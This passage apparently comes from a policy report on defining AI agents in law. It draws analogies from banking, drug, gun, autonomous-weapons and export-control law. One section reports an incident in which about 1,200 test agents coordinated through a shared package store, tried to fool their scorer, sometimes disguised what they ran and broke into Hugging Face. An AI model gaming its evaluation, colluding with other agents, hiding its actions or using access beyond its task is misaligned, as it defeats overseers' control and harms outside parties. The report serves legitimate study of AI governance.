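The duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the AI Office was still writing its guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification. The law on who becomes a provider is therefore largely untested.

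### Models on the user's own computer

All of this assumes there is a company to ask. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, for anyone to download. The model then runs on the user's machine, so the developer has no account to close, sees no requests and keeps no log. The developer may still have duties under the AI Act for publishing the model, but when someone builds an agent with it, only the user is there to be held responsible.

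Such agents are already quite good. Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, in mini-SWE-agent on their own hardware, and it solved 79% of the 445 easier tasks in a software repair test. In Vals AI's runs, the model scored 86% on the whole test, compared with 69% for GPT-5, a model from 2025. *Mingbird* (2026) describes a scaffold for much smaller models that run locally on Windows.

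A regulator can still act before a model's weights are published. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", which means starting protective measures below the dangerous level of capability because somebody will improve the model later. Hu and colleagues' results give some idea of how large the buffer should be. If the regulator tested a model in a bare loop, a better scaffold might add nine points on open-ended projects. Testing it in the best available scaffold would leave a smaller gap, but nobody can test scaffolds that don't exist yet or recall weights once they are published.

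### Four suppliers and one agent

A user can also divide an agent's functions among several services. For example, a man might want software to buy and resell second-hand cameras for as long as it makes money. He pays one company for a chatbot that answers questions about what to buy next, a second to store his notes, a third to send messages at set times and a fourth to place orders when instructed. He then connects the services and leaves them running while he is on holiday.

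No supplier has sold him an agent. Each service performs a bounded task on request and stops, as Drexler recommended. None runs for more than a few seconds, so a limit on unattended hours would not apply, and none combines a loop, outside tools and lasting memory. A limit on the model's capability is the hardest ban to evade by splitting an agent into services, because most of the planning ability stays in one model. Even that limit is imperfect, because researchers have found that combinations of models can do things that none of them would do alone.

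The law can define a system as everything that works together in practice, whoever owns the parts. Under that definition, the man in Dublin has a prohibited agent and is its provider. But each of his suppliers can truthfully say it saw only a question, a note, a reminder or an order. If the suppliers are in four countries, no single authority can make them all produce their records.

A broad definition of a system can also cover ordinary software. The shop's nightly script is already split across separate services, since it uses the operating system's clock, text from a model company and an email provider for delivery. A rule that treated services as one system whenever they exchange data would cover much of the internet, while one that required a common owner would miss the Dublin arrangement. The best test is probably whether the services serve one goal for one person, but the evidence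 of that goal may exist only in a prompt on the user's computer.

### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that agents can combine without anybody connecting them. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and had meant to isolate each one. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how that isolation failed. Two of the three work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits.

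Mistakes in the test made some of the tasks impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and noticed traces of one another in a shared store of software packages. One began leaving messages there, and about 1,200 agents eventually joined in. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the "flags" that counted as proof of success. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scoring program would also check *how* they had got the flags, a check OpenAI had not built. Much of their later activity consisted of attempts to fool the scorer, and the attack grew out of these, apparently as a way to learn how the scorer worked.

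The agents divided the work. One of them, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, sent hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone.

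These findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, studied mainly one week of activity, and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised what it ran, though only on a small scale. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report.

Even so, the case poses a problem for any law that relies on examining agents one at a time. An inspector who read the settings for a single agent would have found an isolated program with a bounded task. But the message board gave the agents a shared memory that nobody had installed. It also let one agent's project pass to a successor, so a time limit on each agent would not have stopped the group from continuing the project.

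Responsibility is easier to assign here than in Dublin because one company owned every agent, but fault is harder to establish. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model involved as an internal prototype that the company never meant to release, so a ban on selling agents would not have applied. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their agents had hacked companies too, after mistakenly getting internet access during tests, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*.

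### Splitting a cash deposit

Legislators have tried different ways to stop people from rearranging their conduct to avoid a rule, and four examples from American law show how well those methods work.

The ban on "structuring", or splitting cash transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, is the closest parallel to splitting an agent into separate services. Structuring is illegal even if the money was obtained legally. The regulations cover several people using several banks over several days, so the ban still applies when accomplices divide the transactions.

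The crime of structuring depends on the customer's purpose, and the courts have argued over how much a prosecutor must prove. Waldemar Ratzlaf went to a Nevada casino with $100,000 in cash to pay a gambling debt. When he learned of the reporting rules, he went to several local banks and bought cheques for less than $10,000 at each. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the government had not proved he knew that structuring itself was illegal. Congress changed the law that same year, so prosecutors no longer have to prove that knowledge, only that the person meant to avoid the report.

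An AI law could copy this rule wherever it sets a numerical limit, such as 24 hours of unattended running. Purpose would be harder to prove than it was with Ratzlaf, because engineers routinely split software into separate services to make it cheaper or easier to repair, while few people have a good reason to visit ten banks in an afternoon. The prosecutor would need a message in which somebody mentions the limit. The rule would not cover the Hugging Face case, because no person arranged for the agents to work together.

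A less well-known part of the banking rules would work better. A bank that knows several cash deposits in one day are for the same person must add them together, whatever that person intended. A regulator could similarly add up the running time or spending of every service that acts for one customer, and count 1,200 agents in one company's test as a single system. But this method works only for quantities that can be added, such as hours or euros, so it can't combine the different functions of a notebook, a calendar and a chatbot.

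### Near-copies of banned drugs

Chemists used to evade drug laws by slightly altering a banned molecule. Congress responded with the Federal Analogue Act of 1986, which treats a substance meant for human consumption as a banned drug if it is "substantially similar" to one. Most courts require similarity in both chemical structure and effect, although a seller's claim that the substance has a similar effect can satisfy the second requirement.

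The obvious complaint about "substantially similar" is that its meaning is uncertain. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado held the Act too vague to apply to a drug called AET, after chemists had disagreed about its structure. The Supreme Court considered the seller's state of mind in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden had supplied "bath salts", a stimulant powder, in packets marked as not for human consumption. The Court held that the government must prove either that he knew the law controlled the substance, or that he knew which substance it was and the features that made it an analogue, even if he did not know it was illegal. It added that requiring this knowledge reduces any problem of vagueness.

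For AI, the legislature would first need a list of banned systems to compare others with. A regulator can test for similar effects fairly easily by running both systems on the same tasks. Comparing structure is nearly useless, because a translation page and a banned agent may share a model, and simple agent loops all look much alike. Without the structural comparison, the rule becomes a capability test with a vaguer threshold.

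The knowledge requirement is the part most worth borrowing. It would distinguish the man in Dublin, who knows what his four services do together, from the company that stores his notes, which does not know. It would also protect developers of general-purpose scaffolds while still covering someone who rebuilds a banned product under a new name. It would not help with harm that no person knew was coming.

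### Bump stocks and parts kits

In 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas fired into a concert crowd using rifles fitted with bump stocks. A bump stock lets a semi-automatic rifle slide back and forth, so recoil knocks the trigger against the shooter's finger many times a second. The government reclassified such rifles as machine guns, which federal law defines as weapons that fire more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger".

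The Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) that a rifle fitted with a bump stock is not a machine gun. The majority reasoned that the trigger has to reset before every shot, so each shot needs its own function of the trigger, however fast the shots come. It also thought the firing was not automatic, since the shooter has to keep pushing the rifle forward. The dissenting justices focused on the shooter's actions, because one pull and a steady push produce a stream of bullets.

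A precise definition of an agent could fail in the same way. If the law bans systems that take many actions "on a single instruction", a developer can require the user to hold down a key that sends the word "continue" after every step. Each action then follows its own instruction, just as each bullet follows its own function of the trigger. A human approver who never refuses has the same effect as the held key. The lesson of Cargill is that legislators should still use exact words, which give honest developers fair warning, but should use them to define what makes a system dangerous. A limit on actions per hour would cover the system with the held key, much as a limit on the rate of fire would have covered the bump stock.

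The following year, in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Court voted seven to two to uphold a regulation based on a more loosely worded statute. The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers any weapon that fires a bullet, "is designed to" do so or "may readily be converted to" do so. Companies had begun selling kits from which a buyer could assemble an untraceable pistol at home, and the regulation, issued in 2022, applied the Act to these kits. One kit, sold as "Buy Build Shoot", contained all the parts of a pistol, and a person could put it together in about 20 minutes with common tools. The majority held that at least some kits are weapons under the Act, without deciding that all are, and this was enough to defeat a challenge to the regulation as a whole.

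It is easy to show that a model can readily be converted into an AI agent. For example, installing mini-SWE-agent takes two commands. A company that sold a model together with an agent loop and instructions for joining them would be selling a kit, and a statute with wording like "can easily be modified" should cover it.

The test has almost no limit when applied to software. Making a pistol from a box of springs takes a lot more work, whereas about a hundred lines of code can turn any good chat model into an agent. Read literally, a convertibility rule would ban the translation page's model along with the kit. A court could avoid this by counting only the parts that one seller supplies or promotes for building an agent, but then the rule would again miss separate suppliers, as it does in Dublin.

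Gun law deals with parts from separate suppliers by regulating one part, the frame or receiver, as if it were a whole gun, and mostly leaving springs and barrels unregulated. The nearest equivalent in an agent is the model, the one part that a user cannot quickly write. But a receiver is useless except in a gun, while a model has many lawful uses, so this rule is a better precedent for licensing models than for banning them. Dealers may sell receivers if they hold a licence and record who bought each one. A company that hosts a model could keep such a record of its customers, but a developer that publishes the weights for anyone to copy could not.

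## How military policy and treaty talks define autonomous weapons

Governments were trying to define autonomy in weapons well before companies sold coding agents. The US Department of Defense adopted a definition of an autonomous weapon in 2012, and diplomats in Geneva agreed on one in September 2026. Weapons should be easier to define than AI agents because they aren't also expected to do unrelated tasks, such as translating letters.

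### Selecting and engaging targets

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force against it. The definition depends on whether a person or the weapon selects the target, not on how intelligent the weapon is, how it was built or how long it runs. A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous even if someone is watching and can stop it.

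A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may find and track possible targets, rank them, choose when to fire and steer itself, as long as a person decides what it attacks.

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has protected American warships since 1980, is autonomous on this definition. In its automatic mode it detects an incoming missile, assesses whether it is a threat and fires by itself, because the crew would have only seconds to react. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is also autonomous. This armed drone circles over an area for hours and dives into an enemy radar when it detects one. Its operators choose the area and the kind of target but not the particular radar. The Javelin, a shoulder-fired homing missile, is semi-autonomous because it steers itself only towards the tank that the gunner locked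 on to before firing.

Some missiles can count as autonomous or not, depending on how they are used. Britain's Brimstone can follow a laser spot that a person holds on one vehicle, or it can fly into an area and search for armoured vehicles by itself. An inspector could not tell which kind of weapon it was by taking it apart, just as nobody can classify Claude Code without knowing its settings.

The directive also excludes some systems, including mines, unguided bombs, unarmed drones and autonomous systems for cyberspace operations. A program that chose enemy computers and broke into them without human approval would therefore fall outside the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, even though it would select and attack targets much as a Harpy does.

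### A review rather than a ban

Directive 3000.09 forbids no class of weapon, although people often describe it as a ban on killer robots. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field it. They consider, among other things, whether tests show that the weapon works as intended, whether it will stay within the time and area its commander set, and whether military lawyers have cleared it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

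Semi-autonomous weapons do not need that approval, and neither do supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided they do not select people as targets. The Phalanx clearly qualifies for this exemption. The 2023 revision added a similar exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers, are also exempt. Of the three test weapons, only the Harpy would need the senior review if an American company developed it today.

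Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, exempt or not, must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 working paper for the UN talks, the United States explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon, the battlefield and the task. The phrase does not require a person to control the weapon by hand. A commander who decides where, when and why to launch a Harpy may have exercised enough judgment, even though nobody sees the radar it hits.

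This test is what Kaplow calls a standard, like "drive reasonably". It is too vague to be a good basis for a criminal law or any other prohibition, but it works better in a licensing system like this one, where officials decide what it requires for each weapon before anyone uses it.

The directive may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump signed a security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to a Washington Post account that Tan (2026) relays in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. By late September the government had not published a new version.

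### Definitions that no weapon meets

Britain used to define autonomous weapons much more narrowly. Doctrine that its Ministry of Defence published in 2011 and restated in 2017 required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and to decide for itself how to achieve what its commander wanted. A system that followed programmed rules in response to its sensors was only "automated". The Phalanx, the Harpy and the Javelin all follow programmed rules, so they did not count as autonomous, and neither did any other weapon then in existence.

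The British government said repeatedly that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Under its own definition, this promise ruled out only machines that nobody could build. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition differed from those of most other governments. The Ministry of Defence has since stopped using it and has declined to adopt a replacement.

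China's 2018 paper for the UN talks lists five characteristics of autonomous weapons. The weapon must be lethal, act without human control through its entire task, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon apparently needs all five to qualify, which would exclude all three test weapons. The Phalanx has an off switch, the Harpy attacks only radars, and none of the three learns anything. An army would probably not want a weapon that met the whole list, because it could not stop the weapon from attacking its own troops.

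In the same month, China announced its support for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In 2022 it kept the five characteristics as its test for "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and accepted that states might regulate other autonomous weapons. The list is at least coherent as a definition of what to ban outright, but a treaty based on it would not change any army's arsenal.

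The consequences attached to each definition probably explain much of the difference between the three countries. The American definition triggers a review that officials can waive, so the Pentagon could make it broad. Britain tied its definition to a promise and China tied its own to a ban, and both definitions were so narrow that no weapon met them.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses a functional definition close to the American one. Its 2021 position defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. After a person activates it, the weapon triggers its own strike when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile", such as the shape of a tank or the signal of a radar. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. The Phalanx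 and the Harpy meet this definition, but the Javelin does not. Landmines also meet it, as very crude autonomous weapons, although the Pentagon explicitly excludes them from its own definition.

The ICRC uses its definition to identify which weapons the law should cover, and proposes separate rules for which of those to ban. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and would limit the rest by target, duration, area and scale.

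### Thirteen years in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. In 2013, its members first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. They decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 members can block a decision.

In 2023 the members told a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts could therefore work on the content of a treaty without agreeing that there should be one. The Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" after each round.

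For much of 2025, delegations debated whether to add "identify" to the draft definition, which then covered weapons that can "select and engage" a target. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, describes this as one of the most debated issues of the week it covers. Adding a verb narrows the definition because a weapon must perform every listed function to be covered. If a separate system or a person at a screen identified the targets and the weapon did the rest, its owner could argue that the definition didn't apply.

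Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that In den Bosch put "identify" back and tried to limit the damage with a new sub-paragraph. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components "that can identify, select, and engage a target" and do so "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks". The new sub-paragraph adds that a system still fits this description if a person sets the parameters of its targets. Without it, the Harpy's owner could have said that the people who loaded its list of radar signals had identified the target.

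### "In a way that results in loss of life"

The word "lethal" in the title of the talks caused a different difficulty, because a weapon that destroys radars may or may not kill the people beside them. The chair first dropped a passage that defined the word. The December draft instead says that a system is not excluded just because it can be used without causing death, for instance to damage an object.

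The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". It must be able to do this "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

Before the adoption, the chair stated for the record how the group understood these words, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. "Capable of" applies to everything after it, including the loss of life. A system's intended purpose and primary function are irrelevant, and the group considered proposals in those terms but did not adopt them. A government therefore cannot exclude a weapon from the description by declaring that it built the weapon only to destroy equipment. Carmakers have more freedom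 under SAE International's levels, which depend on the maker's intent.

The chair also explained that for a "specific group of targets", the personnel must have determined the group themselves, for example by picking out a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the system identifies which objects belong to it, the system is still within paragraph 25. A soldier who sends missiles at six tanks visible on a ridge has chosen a specific group, but one who sends them to attack "any tanks in the valley" has not. The American directive draws much the same distinction, with less explanation.

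The table shows where the three test weapons fall.

| Definition | Phalanx gun | Harpy loitering munition | Javelin homing missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | Autonomous, exempt from senior review | Autonomous, needs senior review | Semi-autonomous |
| Former British doctrine | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| China's 2018 list | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
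| Red Cross | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
| UN draft, December 2025 | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| UN report, September 2026 | Covered if it can hit a crewed aircraft | Covered | Probably not covered |

Most lawyers would probably accept these results, but paragraph 25 is less settled when several machines work together. Aurel Sari examines this problem in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Under the earlier phrase "functionally integrated", a component belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it to function. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without the data. The newer phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it and the nearest launcher may fire. These roles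 can change from one strike to the next, so nobody can say in advance which combination is the weapon.

The chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one and only avoids terms that delegations interpret differently. Sari doubts this because, combined with "capable", the new phrase could make a sensor part of a weapon merely because a weapon might use its data. States might then have to give that sensor the legal review that treaty law requires for new weapons. A ban on AI agents has the same difficulty with an agent whose functions are spread over four suppliers, though an army at least owns all the parts of its network and can be ordered to list them.

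### Judgment, control and 86 seconds

The December draft defines an autonomous weapon in one paragraph and sets out people's obligations over several pages. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects their users cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. This adds little, since those laws already forbid indiscriminate weapons of any kind. The main dispute was over weapons that remain lawful, for which the draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

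The terms "judgment" and "control" come from opposing sides. The United States has long preferred "judgment", which a commander can exercise before launch. The ICRC asks for "meaningful human control", which suggests that a person must still be able to affect what happens after launch. The qualifier "context-appropriate" lets each government decide how much judgment or control it must exercise.

The draft defines these weapons by the absence of human intervention but also requires human control over them, so that control has to come at some other point. The draft suggests that people set limits beforehand on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. It also suggests a means of shutting the weapon off, and a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission without a person's involvement. An investigator could check most of these. For example, if a commander's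 orders allowed a Harpy to hunt for two hours within ten square kilometres, the flight record would show whether it had stayed within those limits. But the draft contains no figures, and it uses "should" rather than "must" when it lists what states are to do.

NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) summarises the Washington Post's account of the last session, based on three people familiar with the talks and documents the newspaper saw. Over about 15 hours, behind closed doors and with the cameras off, American and Russian diplomats had several provisions removed from this part of the draft. These required systems to be "predictable" and "reliable", users to consider ethics, and people to verify AI-identified targets before a strike. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up.

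Verifying targets also matters for systems that are not autonomous weapons. The same account reports that American forces used an Anthropic chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If people chose which of them to strike, the chatbot was not an autonomous weapon under any definition in the table. At about one target every 86 seconds, only a large staff could have spent much longer than that on each one. None of the definitions distinguishes an officer who studies a target from one who approves it unread, so the problem of the nominal approver also arises here, where lives are at stake.

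### A diluted text and its defenders

As soon as the agreement became public, Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots, an alliance of campaign groups, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of weakening the report, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told the Post that the changes could let machines make life-and-death decisions without human control.

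The Dutch foreign minister, whose country had chaired the talks, called the consensus an important step in regulating these weapons. Turkey's delegate called the text a significant achievement, but Turkey's reading of it somewhat supports the campaigners. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations, that paragraph 25 is only descriptive, and that the references to human judgment and control do not require "constant direct human control" of a weapon. It also said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

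The charge of dilution looks sound for the duties, since the Post lists specific deletions and neither the State Department nor Russia's foreign ministry responded to its questions about them. The charge is weaker for the definition. The final text drops "functionally integrated", but that arguably makes the definition broader, and the chair's statement ruled out the excuse that a weapon had some other purpose. States seem to have accepted a wide definition partly because it carried so few obligations. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regrets that the report understates the progress made but still considers the text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. More than 70 states had by then backed the group's work as a basis for negotiations.

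### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The decision on a treaty fell to the CCW's Review Conference, which opened on 16 November 2026 and was due to end on the 20th. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the bargaining. Løvold's newsletter comes from Lex International, a Geneva funder that favours a treaty, so he is not neutral, but he records the changes in wording closely.

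Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the important words were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, a term few people seemed to understand. The treaty's supporters then gave up one term after another to keep Russia and the United States in the talks. At about two on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the proposal no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

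The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states will decide whether the instrument is legally binding only after it is drafted. The United States had argued for voluntary norms, while Russia had argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, a number equal to about three-quarters of the CCW's membership.

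Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion, and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC said it regretted that states had not agreed on a mandate. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will now have to pursue it elsewhere. That would free them from the consensus rule, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might not join.

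### One function, or thousands

After thirteen years, governments had agreed on almost nothing except what an autonomous weapon does, which they described in words close to those the Pentagon used in 2012. They could agree on this because engaging a target is a distinct physical event. Very few machines outside the armed forces engage targets, and doing so usually leaves a wreck or crater that can be investigated.

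General-purpose software has no single function like this. Claude Code edits files, runs commands, sends data and starts other programs, and each of these can be harmless or ruinous depending on the setting. A drafter who adapted the UN wording might write "capable of selecting and carrying out actions without human intervention", which would also cover the shop's nightly script. The word "capable" is also a bigger problem for software than for weapons. A gun that can kill is a weapon whatever its owner says, so a capability test suits it well enough, but the same test would cover a model that can break into a bank even if it is only ever used to translate letters.

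The method might still work for one function at a time, much as a conduct rule names particular acts. A statute could forbid any system that, once started, selects other people's computers and breaks into them without a person choosing each one. That function is nearly as concrete as engaging a target, and the ban would have covered OpenAI's agents when they attacked Hugging Face. It would also cover a tool that a company uses to find weaknesses in its suppliers' systems with their consent, so the drafter would have to write consent into the definition.

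## The Wassenaar control on intrusion software

In December 2013, a year after the Pentagon adopted its definition of an autonomous weapon, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement tried to define a class of dangerous software. These governments, now 42, coordinate their export controls through one list of weapons and another of "dual-use" items, which are civilian goods with military uses. They change the lists by consensus, normally once a year, and each state puts the changes into its own law. A company that wants to send a listed item abroad needs a licence from its government, which can refuse.

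The same change can therefore take effect at different times in different countries. New America's *A Guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that Israel, which is not a member, applies the latest list automatically. South Africa's law referred to the 2010 list, so later additions had no effect there until the country updated its law.

*Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, traces the software controls to the Arab Spring. After the uprisings of 2011, reports showed that Western companies had sold surveillance tools to governments in the region accused of serious human rights violations. Britain then proposed a control on "offensive cyber tools", according to IFEX, a network of free-expression groups. Access Now, a digital rights group, says the control was meant to cover products such as the spyware sold by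 FinFisher and the Italian company Hacking Team. This spyware let customers secretly read a target's computer or phone remotely.

### What the 2013 definition covers

The members called the software that worried them "intrusion software". A program must meet two conditions to count, which spyware on a journalist's phone can illustrate.

First, somebody must have "specially designed or modified" the program so that monitoring tools miss it or so that it gets past protective countermeasures. Monitoring tools include antivirus programs and firewalls. Protective countermeasures are techniques for running code safely, such as sandboxing. Either is enough, so the spyware meets this condition if it hides from the phone's antivirus program.

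Second, the program must do at least one of two things. One is to extract or modify data, as the spyware does when it copies the journalist's messages. The other is to change "the standard execution path of a program or process" so that outside instructions can run. The standard execution path is roughly the series of steps that a program's developers intended it to follow. An attacker might send a message that makes the phone's chat program leave those steps and run the attacker's code.

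Notes to the definition exclude several kinds of product, including debuggers, which programmers use to find faults, and software that owners install to track their equipment. But the definition does not depend on whether the device's owner consented or on what the program is for.

The control covered systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. It also covered "technology" for developing intrusion software, which in export law means the technical information a developer needs. Intrusion software itself did not need a licence, as Just Security, a law and policy website, pointed out at the time. A company selling spyware to a foreign police force would therefore need a licence for the console officers use to run it, but not for the program installed on a target's phone.

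The drafters had a sensible reason for this odd arrangement. Researchers who fight malicious software constantly send one another samples of it, and a direct control would have hindered them. It could also have made the journalist an illegal exporter for crossing a border with an infected phone. The control on technology was harder to reconcile with this aim, because researchers also exchange information about attacks.

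### A patch that fits the definition

*Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software ... Put Security Research and Defense At Risk* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) argues that the definition of intrusion software describes ordinary programming. It compares the techniques the definition covers to a carpenter's saws and hammers.

One of their examples is "hot-patching", or repairing a program while it runs. Suppose a hospital finds a dangerous flaw in a server that it cannot switch off. The server's operating system places the parts of each program at unpredictable positions in memory to make attacks harder, so the patching software scans the memory for the faulty part. It then overwrites the beginning of that part so that the computer jumps to a corrected version.

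The patch has bypassed a protective countermeasure named in the notes to the definition. It has also changed the program's standard execution path to run outside instructions. On a literal reading, the patch is intrusion software, and the tool that delivers it to the server is a controlled item. The toolmaker could reply that it had "specially designed" the patch to repair the server, not to defeat anything. Bratus and colleagues expected a judge who understood the technology to find that such software does defeat the countermeasure. Even if they were wrong, a company would have wanted a lawyer's opinion before sending an urgent repair abroad.

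The exclusions did not solve this, because they name whole products while the definition describes techniques. A debugger is exempt, but it contains a component that diverts other programs from their usual execution path. If someone distributes that component separately, as programmers often do, the exemption may not apply.

Controlling the surrounding tools also helped researchers less than the drafters had hoped. Some researchers write programs that look for flaws and automatically produce exploits, code that takes advantage of those flaws. A working exploit proves that a flaw is dangerous, so developers know to fix it first. But a program that produces exploits is a system for generating intrusion software, and the members had chosen to control such systems.

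Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, meaning roughly software designed to send out other people's data without their informed permission. This definition better describes what spyware does to its victims, and it would not cover the hospital's patch. But if a company sold the exploit that opens a phone separately from the program that copies the messages, the exploit would fall outside the definition.

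### The American proposal of 2015

The EU added the new entries to its own list in 2014. The US Commerce Department did not publish a draft rule in the Federal Register until 20 May 2015. The draft, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), was stricter than the Wassenaar text required. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions outside work for the US government. Officials would normally have refused a licence for anything that included or supported "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker. They could also have demanded the source code.

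The draft confirmed some of the researchers' fears. It applied the control to products for penetration testing, in which a company has its own network attacked to find weak points, and counted "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" as controlled technology. The department estimated that an application would take 58 minutes to fill in, and admitted that it did not know what impact the rule would have.

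The proposal received 264 comments. Bratus (2015) wrote that it was overbroad and vague and would harm American companies that defend computers. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences, since its engineers in different countries discuss flaws by email, in chat and in bug reports. Under American export rules, even telling a foreign colleague in the same office about a flaw can count as an export. Civil-liberties groups were in a more awkward position because they had wanted controls on spyware. In joint comments, EFF (2015) and its allies supported the aim, described the abuses that spyware exports had made possible, and asked for narrower rules that would spare research and testing tools.

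Export controls generally exempt information that is already public. A researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might therefore have needed a licence to warn the company privately, but not to publish the flaw, even though publishing it would also reveal it to criminals.

The text was already affecting people in countries that had adopted it. According to RCE Security, a researcher's blog, a British student did not publish his dissertation in full because he could not tell what the rules allowed. In 2015, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in Tokyo where researchers break into phones for prizes and the makers then learn how to fix them. The company blamed the difficulty of getting licences in time. These cases show that the text caused harm, but the extent is unknown because nobody has counted how much research people abandoned or kept to themselves.

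In July 2015, days after the comment period closed, the Commerce Department announced that it would replace the draft. By early 2016 the US government had concluded that rewording the American rule would not be enough, and that it had to renegotiate the international text.

### Repairing the text

The United States wanted the other members to drop the control on technology, but at their December 2016 meeting they agreed only to a smaller change. Slides from the Wassenaar Arrangement give the new wording, which covers systems for the "generation, command and control or delivery" of intrusion software. "Command and control" replaced the "operation" of such software and "communication with" it. The old wording could have covered a defensive program that exchanged data with malware to study it. The new phrase is the security industry's term for directing infected machines remotely, so it describes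 the police console well.

The main repair came in December 2017. The members kept the control on technology but exempted two activities from it:

- *Vulnerability disclosure*, which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them.
- *Cyber incident response*, which means exchanging the information needed to deal with an attack.

They also exempted software that only delivers updates authorised by the owner or administrator of the receiving system. This exemption covered the hospital's patch. All three exemptions depend on purpose or consent, which the original definition had left out.

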